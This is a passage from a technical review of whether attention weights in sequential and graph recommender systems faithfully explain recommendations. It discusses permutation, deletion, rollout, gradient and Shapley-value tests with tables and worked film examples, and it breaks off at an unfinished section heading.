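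$$s_{uk} = \sum_{p=1}^{4} \alpha_{up}\, s^{(p)}_{uk} + \beta\, s^{(\mathrm{ID})}_{uk}.$$

Here $s^{(p)}_{uk}$ is the score of product $k$ for user $u$ according to pretrained model $p$, and the last term is a score that uses no text or pictures. The attention weights $\alpha_{up}$ differ between users but not between products. They measure how much the titles and pictures count for a given user, but not which past purchase mattered.

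After training, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights across users, so that each person's recommendations used somebody else's weights. Performance decreased. Only the direction of the change is given in the paper, and the figures are in a supplement.

Permuting attention weights between users tests whether the weights are specific to their users, so it would miss weights that matter but are the same for everyone. Kim and colleagues came across such a case during development, when training often gave one pretrained model far more weight than the others for every user. They added a penalty that pushes each model's average weight across all users towards a quarter. With this penalty, any preference for pictures over titles has to vary from user to user, and some individual weights come close to 0.9.

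The paper does give figures for a related comparison, in which the researchers retrained UF²O with simpler weights. The table shows the percentage of users whose next purchase appeared among the top 20 recommendations, averaged over five training runs.

| Weights on the four pretrained models | Sports | Toys | Beauty | Arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each user | 5.60 | 6.54 | 4.94 | 7.22 |
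| Different for each user, no penalty | 5.52 | 6.09 | 4.64 | 7.06 |
| Learned, but the same for all users | 5.24 | 6.42 | 4.62 | 7.11 |
| Equal | 5.28 | 6.41 | 4.62 | 7.05 |

Equal weights reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 6.5 per cent relative to the full model. Learning one set of weights for all users was hardly better than using equal weights, so nearly all of the benefit comes from adapting the weights to each user, which fits the shuffle result. Learned weights are not always better than equal ones. Without the penalty (second row), user-specific attention did clearly worse than equal weights on Toys and about the same on Beauty and Arts.

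Kim and colleagues also found that UF²O tends to give a user higher weights on the pretrained models that help with that user's recommendations. This finding supports treating the weights as explanations more than the shuffle does, because it connects the size of a weight to the usefulness of what it multiplies. It is still a tendency across users, so one shopper's weight of 0.7 on a picture model could be an exception.

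### Giving products the wrong text

*Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of the tests described so far. Its recommender, LIME-Rec, adds up three weighted scores for each product. One comes from SASRec, one from counts of which products appear close together in users' histories, and one from how closely the product's text matches the text of the user's past purchases. A small component called a gate sets the weights.

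Chen and colleagues tested whether the text score depends on the right text by shuffling the text vectors among the products, so that a shampoo might get the description of a nail file. They kept SASRec fixed and refitted the gate for each of ten shuffles. The last row of the table comes from their separate runs without the text score.

| | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's weight on correct text | 0.327 | 0.408 | 0.345 |
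| Gate's weight on shuffled text | 0.216 | 0.208 | 0.197 |
| Fall in top-ten recall, text shuffled | 15.7% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Fall in top-ten recall, text score removed | 9.1% | 11.7% | 7.3% |

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the match between products and their text matters for accuracy, and it clearly does. The second row is more relevant to reading weights as explanations, because it shows that the gate still gives about a fifth of the weight to descriptions of the wrong products. In the last two rows, recall fell further with the shuffled text than with no text, which suggests that the shuffled text did harm and that a weight of zero would probably have served users better.

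Part of the reason may be that the gate starts with a weight of 0.25 on the text, and four passes over the data lowered it only slightly. Another possible reason is the way the weights are fitted. The three weights must sum to one, and the loss multiplies the combined score by a fixed factor of 20 before turning it into probabilities. Shifting weight to a score that barely distinguishes between products makes the predictions less confident, which can lower the loss even if the ranking gets slightly worse.

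The gate failed more severely in another experiment by Chen and colleagues. When they removed from the ranking the products a user had already interacted with and refitted the gate, it relied on the text score alone. Recall on Beauty was then 0.0512, half of the 0.1025 that fixed weights achieved.

This gate is not attention, although its weights are also positive and sum to one. It computes them from 14 summary statistics, such as the length of the history and how far the best score stands out from the rest, instead of comparing queries with keys. It also weighs three whole scoring methods, whereas NAIS and SASRec weigh history items. The experiment refits the gate after each shuffle, so it measures what the correct text adds after the gate has adjusted. An attention permutation test doesn't allow that adjustment. In both cases, a softmax can leave a sizable weight on an input that adds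 nothing useful, so the weight alone doesn't show that the input helped.

An experiment with actual attention supports the same conclusion. *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) studies recommenders that explain a suggestion by a path through a graph of users and items. The researchers added an irrelevant path, for example one through very distant users, and examined the attention weights across ten independent runs. The weights did not distinguish the added path from the real ones. The researchers note that such a path might do little harm to the recommendations but would make a far-fetched explanation.

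### Learned weights against equal weights

Many recommender papers include an experiment that replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights or removes attention. Researchers usually retrain the model for this, so the results don't show whether a particular trained model relies on its weights, but they are useful background for permutation tests.

The results for graph recommenders conflict. When Wang and colleagues gave all the neighbours of a node in KGAT the same weight, accuracy dropped, in most cases by more than when they removed the component that learns vectors from the facts in the graph. *LightKG* (2025) repeated the comparison with different amounts of training data and concluded that attention in such models is "useless even harmful", but its own figures are less clear. On music data from Last.FM, removing attention from KGAT raised the mean reciprocal rank by 2, 16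 and 17 per cent at three training sizes and lowered it by 10 per cent at a fourth. On MovieLens, the differences were in both directions and at most about 4 per cent.

On the Amazon data in *LightKG*, removing attention lowered KGAT's recall by 1 to 10 per cent at every training size. *LightKG* attributes the decline to a crude method of removal that damaged the model's structure. That may be right, but the same objection would apply to the results that favour its conclusion. Changes that switch direction from one training size to the next look more like variation between training runs than a steady effect of attention.

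Another graph recommender depends on attention much more. In *Attentive Knowledge-aware Graph Convolutional Networks with Collaborative Guidance for Personalized Recommendation* (2021), removing attention reduced recall by 27 per cent on music, 10 to 11 per cent on books and restaurants, and 4 per cent on films. So the value of attention in a single design can vary about sevenfold between datasets.

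The difference is smaller but more consistent in news recommenders. *LSNR* (2026) compares attention over the articles a reader has clicked with a plain average. The average scored 2 to 5 per cent lower on two news benchmarks, and no other fixed way of combining the articles did well on both. The comparison changed only one of the model's two descriptions of the reader, which may have made the drop smaller. *Simplifying Content-Based Neural News Recommendation* (2023) proposes replacing elaborate models of the reader with a plain average, so that a candidate's score is the mean of its matches with the clicked articles.

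These losses are mostly far below the 50 per cent or so that Vashishth and colleagues found for pairs of texts.

In sequential recommenders, equal weights can outperform learned ones. *HAM* (2020) averages a user's most recent items with equal weights and compares this with HGN, which learns a gate for each item. On six datasets, HAM's recall in the top ten was between 0.3 and 18 per cent higher than HGN's. HAM also beat SASRec on five of the six, though SASRec did better on both books and comics when the data were split differently. HAM also differs from HGN in averaging the last few items separately, so the improvement can't all be attributed to equal weighting. *HAM* suggests that learned weights might do worse because most users have interacted with few items and most items have few users, which leaves little data for learning the weights. For rarely chosen items, HGN's gates stayed near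 0.5, their starting value.

### How much SASRec's weights depend on the items

SASRec's attention weights could depend on the items themselves or on their positions in the history. Kang and McAuley averaged the weights over all their training sequences. With position vectors, attention leaned towards recent items, especially in the higher layer. Without them, it was essentially uniform over the earlier items. Such averages can look flat even if individual users' weights peak sharply in different places, so they don't prove that the items themselves have no effect.

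In *Modeling Sequences as Star Graphs to Address Over-smoothing in Self-attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2023), Peng, Parthasarathy and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the entropy of each set of weights, $H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$, and then averaging the entropies. Entropy measures how spread out the weights are and is highest when they are all equal. The average entropy in SASRec's first block was barely below that maximum on two Amazon datasets and one of children's books. Peng and colleagues conclude that the learned weights add little information on data this sparse.

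However, entropy can stay close to its maximum even when one item stands out. If one film in a history of 200 has a weight of 0.05, ten times its equal share, and the others split the rest evenly, the entropy is still 98.7 per cent of the maximum. A heat map would show that film as a bright spot. Their finding also concerns only the first block, whereas explanations often use the last. They found that the item vectors in a sequence grow more alike from block to block, which is another reason shuffling the weights in a later block might have little effect.

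*Learning Positional Attention for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) tests the role of position more directly by replacing SASRec's attention with weights that depend only on an item's place in the history. SASRec put the user's next item in the top ten for 23.5 per cent of users on MovieLens and 8.1 per cent on Amazon beauty products. The two position-only versions reached 22.6 and 24.2 per cent on MovieLens, and 8.1 and 8.2 per cent on beauty products. These versions use the same weights for every user with a history of the same length, so an explanation based on the weights would always name the item in the same place, perhaps the latest one, whatever it was. SASRec's own weights may carry more information, but its accuracy on these datasets is no reason to assume that they do.

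### A stronger test

None of these studies combines the measurements that a convincing permutation test for a recommender would need. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) provides a useful example from outside the field. It fixed all attention weights at equal values during both training and evaluation, and changed nothing else. Across six combinations of model and dataset, average performance moved by at most 0.36 points, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The study then measured the entropy of the original weights, which was above 99.8 per cent of its maximum in every case. The original weights were already almost equal, which helps to explain why fixing them at equal values changed performance so little.

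A test on a recommender could follow the same logic. It should also shuffle the weights that the explanation uses, which the Milano-Bicocca test did not do, and cover thousands of users.

It also needs several training runs from different random starting values, because a result from one run may not hold in another. Five is a sensible minimum for comparing runs in pairs. Kim and colleagues used an exact one-sided Wilcoxon test on five pairs, which can give a p-value no smaller than 1/32, or about 0.03. Reaching that value requires the same method to win in all five runs, since a single loss, however narrow, raises the p-value to at least 0.06. With four runs the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even with extra shuffles of the same model.

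The test should use equal weights as a baseline, both by inserting them into the trained model and by retraining the model with them. In a sequential recommender, it should also include weights based only on position, which are probably the more demanding baseline. If the average weights for each position reproduce a user's recommendations, the items had little influence on how the model distributed its attention.

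The test should measure changes in the ranked list that a user would see. For each shuffle of the attention weights, researchers can record whether the recommended item stays in the top ten and use rank-biased overlap to measure how similar the new list is to the original. For comparison, they can measure the overlap between lists from two separately trained models with unshuffled weights. If retraining alone replaces four of the ten items, a shuffle that replaces one has a relatively small effect.

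Results should also be split by how peaked the weights are. A convenient measure is the effective number of items,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2},$$

which equals the length of the history when all weights are equal and 1 when a single item has all the weight. It reacts to peaks more strongly than entropy does. In the history of 200 films where one has a weight of 0.05, it falls to 142. A small change after shuffling means little for users whose weights are nearly equal, but more for users with an effective number of two or three. A single average over both groups would hide the difference.

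Even with these additions, a full shuffle can't show whether the item named in the explanation deserves its place, but a simple variation can help. Instead of shuffling everything, exchange the largest weight with that of one other item, and repeat this for each of the other items in turn. In a model that scores candidates by a weighted sum of matches, exchanging the weights of items 1 and $j$ changes the score by

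$$(\alpha_1 - \alpha_j)(s_j - s_1).$$

Since $\alpha_1$ is the largest weight, the score falls only if item 1 matches the candidate better than item $j$ does. The direction of the change is therefore informative, unlike in a full shuffle.

In the earlier example, films A, B and C had matches of 3, 1 and −1. In the model that gave A a weight of 0.7, the two exchanges lower the score by 1.0 and 2.4, an average fall of 1.7. In the model that gave B a weight of 0.7, one exchange raises the score by 1.0 and the other lowers it by 1.2, an average fall of 0.1. The full shuffle barely separated these two models, but the exchanges support "because you watched A" in the first and give almost no support to "because you watched B" in the second.

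## Agreement with gradients and Shapley values

Researchers can also test attention weights without changing them, by checking whether the weights rank a user's history items in the same order as another measure of importance. Jain and Wallace found that attention and gradients often disagreed in text models. In the 2021 Edinburgh thesis, Baumhauer made the same comparison for recommenders, using attention rollout to combine the weights of all layers. The combined weights agreed almost perfectly with gradients but much less with Shapley values. The agreement with gradients is poor evidence that the weights are faithful, because the way attention works nearly guarantees it.

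### Attention rollout

Because stacked layers mix the items, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original inputs. The method first averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one table of weights $A^{(\ell)}$, with a row for each receiving position. It then accounts for the skip connection by giving half of every row to the position's own vector, and multiplies the tables together from the last layer to the first:

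$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ the number of layers. Each entry of $R$ takes the product of the weights along each path from one input to one final position, and sums these products over all such paths. For a recommendation, the row for the final position gives one score per item.

Suppose a user watches *Alien*, *Gravity* and *Paddington* in that order, and a two-layer SASRec with one head produces these invented weights.

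| Row | *Alien* | *Gravity* | *Paddington* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position of *Alien* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position of *Gravity* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position of *Paddington* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, position of *Paddington* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Rollout score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

With the skip connection, the layer 2 row becomes 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. *Alien* reaches the output through its own position (0.05 × 1), the position of *Gravity* (0.35 × 0.4) and the position of *Paddington* (0.6 × 0.2), for a total of 0.31. It moves ahead of *Gravity*, which has seven times as much weight in the last layer. *Paddington* comes first, partly because the skip connections alone guarantee the latest film a quarter of the total.

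That guarantee comes from the formula, which always gives the skip connection a share of one half, however long the vectors are. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout also leaves out the matrices that produce the value vectors and the layer's output, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads information through a model, not as a faithful explanation of the model's predictions.

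Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early inputs in models that block attention to later ones, as SASRec does. If every position in the example spread its attention equally over the films it could attend to, the scores would be 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. *Alien* would score higher than *Gravity* only because more positions can attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using rollout on such models, but the formula in Baumhauer's thesis does not include this correction.

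Their own tests gave mixed results. In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the effect of blanking out each word had a correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. In a larger pretrained model that classifies sentences from film reviews, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13.

### Correlations on four datasets

Baumhauer trained SASRec and BERT4Rec with one, two and three layers on four datasets: MovieLens films, video games from the Steam store, and beauty products and video games from Amazon. The thesis ranks the items in each of 1,000 histories per setting separately by attention weight, rollout score, gradient and absolute Shapley value. The gradient score is the length of the vector $\partial S/\partial x_j$, where $S$ is the candidate's score and $x_j$ is the vector of history item $j$. The Shapley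 values are estimated from 1,024 random subsets of the history. The thesis compares pairs of rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The table shows the average correlations for the two-layer models.

| Model and dataset | Last-layer weights and gradients | Rollout and gradients | Rollout and absolute Shapley values |
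|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| SASRec, Games | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| BERT4Rec, MovieLens | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| BERT4Rec, Games | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

With one layer, rollout's correlation with gradients was at least 0.98 on every dataset for SASRec and at least 0.96 for BERT4Rec. With three layers, it stayed above 0.9 for BERT4Rec but fell to 0.71 for SASRec on both Amazon datasets. The correlation also stayed high with two heads per layer. In BERT4Rec on Steam, the two heads of the first layer ranked the items quite differently, with a correlation of 0.24, so a heat map of either head alone could mislead. Rollout, which averages the heads, still had a correlation of 0.95 with gradients.

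The thesis's results for Shapley values are less encouraging. For one-layer SASRec models, rollout's average correlation with absolute Shapley values ranged from 0.12 on Beauty to 0.48 on MovieLens. The correlation varied widely between individual histories. On Beauty, its standard deviation was 0.48, about what random rankings of five items would produce.

Baumhauer concludes that raw attention may not be an explanation, but that rollout is a promising tool and "may serve as explanation for sequential recommender systems". The thesis's main evidence for this is the gradient correlations, with some support from a deletion experiment in which attention did about as well as gradients.

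### Why rollout and gradients agree

The simplest case is a BERT4Rec model with one layer and one head. Applying the chain rule to the attention formula gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j\,\big[\,u + (m_j - \bar m)\,w\,\big].$$

The vectors $u$ and $w$ are the same for every history item. $m_j$ measures how strongly item $j$'s value vector raises the candidate's score, and $\bar m$ is the attention-weighted average of the $m_j$. The first term in the brackets is the item's effect through its own value vector, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_j$ because, when an item's weight is small, its value vector contributes little to the average and a small change in its raw score barely changes the softmax output.

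The length of the gradient is therefore the attention weight multiplied by the length of the bracket. If the brackets had equal lengths, gradient size and attention would rank the items identically, even in a model whose largest weights fell on items that hardly affected the score. In the earlier *Interstellar* example, with the weights held fixed, the gradients have lengths of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 times the length of the candidate's vector. Gradient size ranks *Alien* first, as attention does, although *Alien* was lowering the score.

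SASRec differs in that the latest item's vector also goes straight to the output through the skip connection, so that item usually has a large gradient whatever its weight. This explains why rollout improves on raw attention even with a single layer. One-layer rollout halves every weight and adds a half to the latest item's, which moves that item to first place and leaves the order of the others unchanged. On Beauty, this raised the correlation with gradients from 0.60 to 0.99. Moving one item has such a large effect because the histories are short. In a list of four, for example, moving the lowest-ranked item to the top lowers a perfect correlation to −0.2. Rollout correctly accounts for the latest item's direct route to the output, but the rule "put the latest item first" would have captured this equally well.

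Baumhauer concedes that some correlation with gradients is unsurprising, but argues that it isn't mathematically necessary, since the three-layer SASRec models reached only 0.71 on two datasets. This argument works for three layers, where the formula above no longer holds exactly. But it doesn't show that the near-perfect correlations for one layer, the most striking in the thesis, weren't mathematically necessary.

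The thesis also tracks the correlations over ten epochs of training. The correlations between raw attention and the other measures were unstable and sometimes started below zero, while the correlation between rollout and gradients was usually high throughout. Baumhauer treats this stability as evidence for rollout. But two scores that share a factor should agree even before the model has learned much, so the shared factor explains the stability at least as well. Computing the correlation between rollout and gradients in an untrained model with random parameters would help distinguish these explanations. If it were still close to 1, a high correlation after training would be little evidence that training had made attention informative.

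Even agreement that wasn't built in would have limited value, because gradients are not the true measure of importance. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared rollout with five other explanation methods on a Transformer that classifies text. Kendall's τ between rollout and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The other methods mostly disagreed with each other too. Two pairs reached about 0.4 to 0.6, but in each pair one method is a variant of the other, so high agreement can reflect a shared calculation. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, argued that rank correlation is not an objective test unless the correct ranking is known. Neely and colleagues suggest having people judge whether explanations match their intuition, but that would measure plausibility.

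Although rollout's correlation with gradients in the thesis is 0.97 or 0.98 for SASRec on MovieLens, rollout did no better than random scores for the same model and dataset in a masking benchmark by Pandey and colleagues.

### Disagreement with Shapley values

Shapley values are a harder test for attention because they depend on how each item in a user's history affects a particular candidate's score, whereas in SASRec and BERT4Rec all candidates share the same rollout scores. If different items in the history support *Goldfinger* and *Toy Story*, the two films will have different Shapley values, and rollout can't match both.

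Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They also prove that attention flow, an alternative to rollout that treats the weights as the capacities of a network of pipes, does produce Shapley values within each layer. But because attention flow is computed from the weights alone, it would give *Goldfinger* and *Toy Story* the same scores, so these cannot be the Shapley values of each film's recommendation score.

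Some of the disagreement in the thesis may come from how it removes an item. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the definition of "absent" is often the most consequential choice in calculating Shapley values. Baumhauer makes an item absent by blocking all attention to it. In SASRec, the latest item's vector still reaches the output through the skip connections, so its Shapley value omits its most direct route, which rollout counts heavily. This may be why switching from raw attention to one-layer rollout lowered the correlation with Shapley values on Beauty from 0.26 to 0.12 but raised the correlation with gradients.

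BERT4Rec avoids the problem because its final position holds the placeholder, so blocking attention to a history item removes that item completely. Its figures are therefore fairer to quote. Rollout's correlation with absolute Shapley values was 0.48 to 0.58 with one layer and 0.34 to 0.45 with three. The rankings are related, but not closely enough to use one in place of the other.

A recommender usually shows only one or a few reasons, so agreement at the top of the ranking matters most. For one-layer models, Baumhauer compared the three items with the largest attention weights to the three with the largest absolute Shapley values. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between these two sets. The similarity is 0.2 if the sets share one item, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three.

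| | MovieLens | Steam | Beauty | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The thesis presents these figures as substantial agreement, except on MovieLens. But short histories force the two sets to overlap. The median customer in the Beauty data has six recorded items, and holding back the last two leaves a history of four. Two random sets of three items have an average similarity of 0.63 when drawn from four items, and 0.46 when drawn from five. The agreement on Beauty may therefore be no better than chance, and testing this would require a comparison with random rankings of the same histories.

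MovieLens histories run to 50 films, so chance overlap is about 0.04. The average of 0.08 is higher but still very low. Since sharing even one film gives a similarity of 0.2, the two sets must have shared no films in at least 60 per cent of the histories. If X came from the attention weights, "because you watched X" would name a film outside the Shapley top three for most of these users.

Baumhauer also tested whether the rankings agree more towards the top, using two scores that emphasise the top ranks to different degrees. The more top-heavy score was higher in all eight cases, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that unimportant inputs add noise to rank correlations. The differences were small, though, for example 0.609 against 0.635 for SASRec on MovieLens and 0.296 against 0.300 on Beauty.

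Biccari and colleagues found closer agreement among the top-ranked variables in a Transformer that predicts age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. Rollout and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values shared between 50 and 78 per cent of their top six variables on average, depending on the number of layers, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance. The correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. Their approximation uses each variable's value as well as the gradient, so it does not have gradient length's simple link with attention.

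The agreement between attention weights and Shapley values can also depend on when training stops. For SASRec on MovieLens, recommendation accuracy levelled off before the correlation between the two rose. The thesis does not explain why, but the result shows that a model can recommend fairly well while its attention weights are a poor guide to what each film contributes.

### Items that count against a recommendation

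Unlike attention weights and rollout scores, Shapley values can be negative. Baumhauer illustrates the difference with a MovieLens user for whom a two-layer SASRec model predicted the James Bond film *Goldfinger*. *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*, one of the ten films the user had watched most recently, had a clearly negative Shapley value, so having watched it made *Goldfinger* a less likely recommendation. Rollout marked *E.T.* as important without showing the direction of its effect. An explanation based on the highest rollout scores could therefore tell the user that *Goldfinger* was recommended "because you watched *E.T.*", even though watching it counted against the recommendation.

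The thesis compares attention with absolute Shapley values, so attention gets credit for finding such films. This is a fair test of whether attention finds influential items, but it makes the correlations look better than they would for the explanations that services display, which cite only positive reasons.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

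$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*).$$

If an explanation gives an input a positive score, $\Delta C$ should also be positive, meaning that the model's confidence falls when the input is removed. If the signs differ, the mismatch is a violation. Attention produces a violation in the *Interstellar* example because it selects *Alien*, and removing *Alien* raises the model's confidence.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods on text classification, question answering and visual question answering. The table shows the percentage of violations for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attention weight.

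| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |

Liu and colleagues attribute attention's failures largely to its missing sign. The last two rows suggest that this is about half of the explanation. Multiplying by the sign keeps the same top input and corrects its direction, while multiplying by the size leaves every score positive but can change which input ranks first. Each change removes a large share of the violations, so attention often gave the wrong input the highest weight, in addition to lacking a sign.

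Rollout did only slightly better than random scores in two Transformers that answer questions about images. It produced violations in 43 per cent of cases, against 45 per cent for raw attention and 47 per cent for random scores. A method that combines attention with gradients in every layer produced them in 21 per cent. None of these models is a recommender, and the test counts small and large rises in confidence equally, so some violations may matter little. Still, rollout's near-random result is a reason not to assume that its top item supports the recommendation.

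Multiplying the weight by the gradient doesn't always help. In a model that scores candidates by a weighted sum of matches, weight × gradient equals weight × match. In the earlier example where film B had a weight of 0.7, this product is positive and largest for B. Yet removing B raises the score, so the combined method would also produce a violation.

Baumhauer proposes to recover the sign with leave-one-out scores, by choosing items that rank high on attention and whose removal lowers the prediction. A history of 50 items needs only 50 extra scores, which a graphics processor can compute in one batch. This method would prevent the *E.T.* mistake. But a service that has computed those scores could choose its reasons from them directly, so it is unclear what attention would add.

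### Calibration and repeated training

*Model Explanations under Calibration* (Jain and Madhyastha, 2019), an early study of a recommender's attention, found that DeepICF was overconfident on a million MovieLens ratings. DeepICF is a relative of NAIS that passes the attention-weighted average through further layers. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are correct, whereas an overconfident model gets fewer right.

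Jain and Madhyastha then shuffled the model's attention weights 100 times for each test case and averaged the changes in the predicted probability. This permutation test is earlier and much larger than the Milano-Bicocca one. The more confident the model was, the less the shuffling changed its output. They conclude that attention explanations become less reliable when predictions are overconfident.

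Saturation near 0 and 1 offers a simpler explanation. A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all raw scores by a constant after training. If a shuffle lowers a raw score from 6 to 4, the probability falls by 0.016. If the scores are first divided by four, the same shuffle lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, and the probability falls by 0.087. The model now looks more than five times as sensitive to its attention weights, although the weights and the ranked list are the same. The study would have needed to report changes in raw scores or ranks to separate the two explanations.

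The same doubt applies to Jain and Madhyastha's remedy. The training data had four negative examples for every positive one, and they retrained the model with a loss that gave both classes equal influence. The new model was much more sensitive to shuffling, which they take as a sign of more reliable explanations. But the new loss also changes how confident the model is, and it doesn't necessarily improve calibration. It trains the model as if half of all examples were positive, whereas only one in a hundred test examples was. Accuracy fell slightly, with the right film appearing in the top ten in 68.6 per cent of cases, down from 70.4 per cent.

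Their most useful result came from training the original model ten times from different random seeds and comparing the 10 per cent of history items with the most attention in each run. For confident positive predictions, the average Jaccard similarity between runs was about 0.5, so two runs typically shared about two thirds of these items. That is far above chance. Accuracy hardly differed between the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, so similarly accurate copies of the same recommender could give a user different reasons for the same film.

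This variation also limits what the correlations in the thesis can establish, even with averaging over 1,000 histories, because Baumhauer had the computing budget for only one training run per setting.

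## Deleting or masking the most attended items

Deletion and masking tests compare attention weights with the model's own behaviour rather than with other explanation methods, such as gradients and Shapley values. Researchers remove or mask the history items with the most attention, run the model again and record how the recommendation changes. If the weights rank the items correctly, removing those at the top should change the recommendation more than removing those at the bottom.

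A permutation test shuffles only the weights and keeps every item in the history. Deletion removes items, and the model computes new weights for the rest. Shuffling can therefore show that the output depends on the weights, and deletion can show whether the items with large weights are the ones that matter. In the earlier example, shuffling clearly changed the output of the model that gave film B a weight of 0.7. But removing B raised the candidate's score, so a deletion test would have shown that B was a poor explanation.

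Deletion can also mislead when items are redundant, as with the two *Paddington* films, because removing one may change nothing while the other remains. Deleting several highly ranked items together reduces this problem.

### Early tests on text and films

Researchers had already explained text models by erasing words, and Serrano and Smith applied the idea to attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This is the same as deleting the item in a model like NAIS, because the softmax would rescale the other weights in the same way. If a model mixes its inputs before the attention layer, however, some information about the erased input remains at other positions.

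Serrano and Smith's main models assign attention weights to the sentences of a document. In 8 to 12 per cent of documents, erasing the most attended sentence changed the predicted label but erasing a random one did not. The reverse happened in 1 to 3 per cent, and in most documents neither erasure changed the label. Serrano and Smith then erased inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often needed fewer erasures than ranking by the weights themselves. In models that didn't mix the word vectors before the attention layer, the two rankings performed about equally well.

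They warn that a change of label is too coarse a measure for tasks with many possible outputs, where almost any erasure might change the top answer. This warning applies to recommenders, which choose among thousands of items.

*Recommendation with Attribute-aware Product Networks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced eRAN, a recommender that gives each user attention weights over a film's actors, director and genres. The researchers picked the 40 users with the most attention on actors, the 40 with the least and 40 at random. They then removed a whole type of information, the data on shared actors, and trained a new model. Its recommendations were worst for the first group and best for the second, with the random users in between. The researchers concluded that the first group cares more about actors.

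The ordering is what one would expect if the weights were meaningful, but the comparison is between users, so it doesn't show that removing a user's most attended attribute hurts performance more than removing another one. Liu, Wu and colleagues compare the groups' performance after the removal rather than how much it dropped, and performance for the first group may already have been worse before the removal. Since the model was retrained, the result also depends on how well other information can replace the actor information, as in the experiments that retrained NARRE without reviews.

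### Baumhauer's deletion curves

Baumhauer deleted items one after another from the input histories of two-layer SASRec and BERT4Rec models with one head per layer. The thesis uses 500 histories from each of four datasets, with 50 films per history for MovieLens and 25 items per history for the others. It compares deletion orders based on attention, rollout, gradients and absolute Shapley values with a random order. After each deletion, Baumhauer measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next item had changed.

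Deleting items in random order changed the predictions most slowly in every case. Attention, rollout and gradients performed about equally well, which Baumhauer attributes partly to the correlations between them. Shapley values did slightly better than the other methods for BERT4Rec, but for SASRec they did worse than the others and better than random order. Baumhauer counts these results as support for attention as an explanation.

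These results show that attention identifies influential items better than chance. But the test favours attention over Shapley values, because it measures the change in the probabilities of all items, while a Shapley value describes an item's effect on a single candidate. A film that strongly affects the rest of the list but not *Goldfinger* should have a small Shapley value for *Goldfinger*, and the test would count that as an error. The poor result for SASRec may also come from how the thesis calculates Shapley values, which leaves out the latest item's direct route to the output.

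The measure also ignores the direction of the change. Deleting *E.T.* could make *Goldfinger* more likely and still count in favour of a ranking that put *E.T.* first. The thesis calls its measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its formula is the average of two KL divergences, which has no upper limit. Some of its curves are plotted on axes that run to 3, while a true Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69.

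Deleting items in random order is an easy baseline to beat in a sequential recommender. Deleting the latest item first also needs no attention weights, and it would be a harder baseline because the latest item is often the best clue to the next. The thesis doesn't include this comparison.

Baumhauer noticed that SASRec's predictions mostly changed slowly at first and faster later, while BERT4Rec's changed quickly from the start. The thesis suggests that BERT4Rec relies on a few very important items and SASRec on many, which fits with SASRec's more evenly spread attention. But BERT4Rec was trained to predict probabilities over the whole catalogue, and SASRec to tell the next item from one random alternative. The sharpness of their probabilities may therefore differ, which would also affect the shape of the curves.

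### Keeping only the most attended inputs

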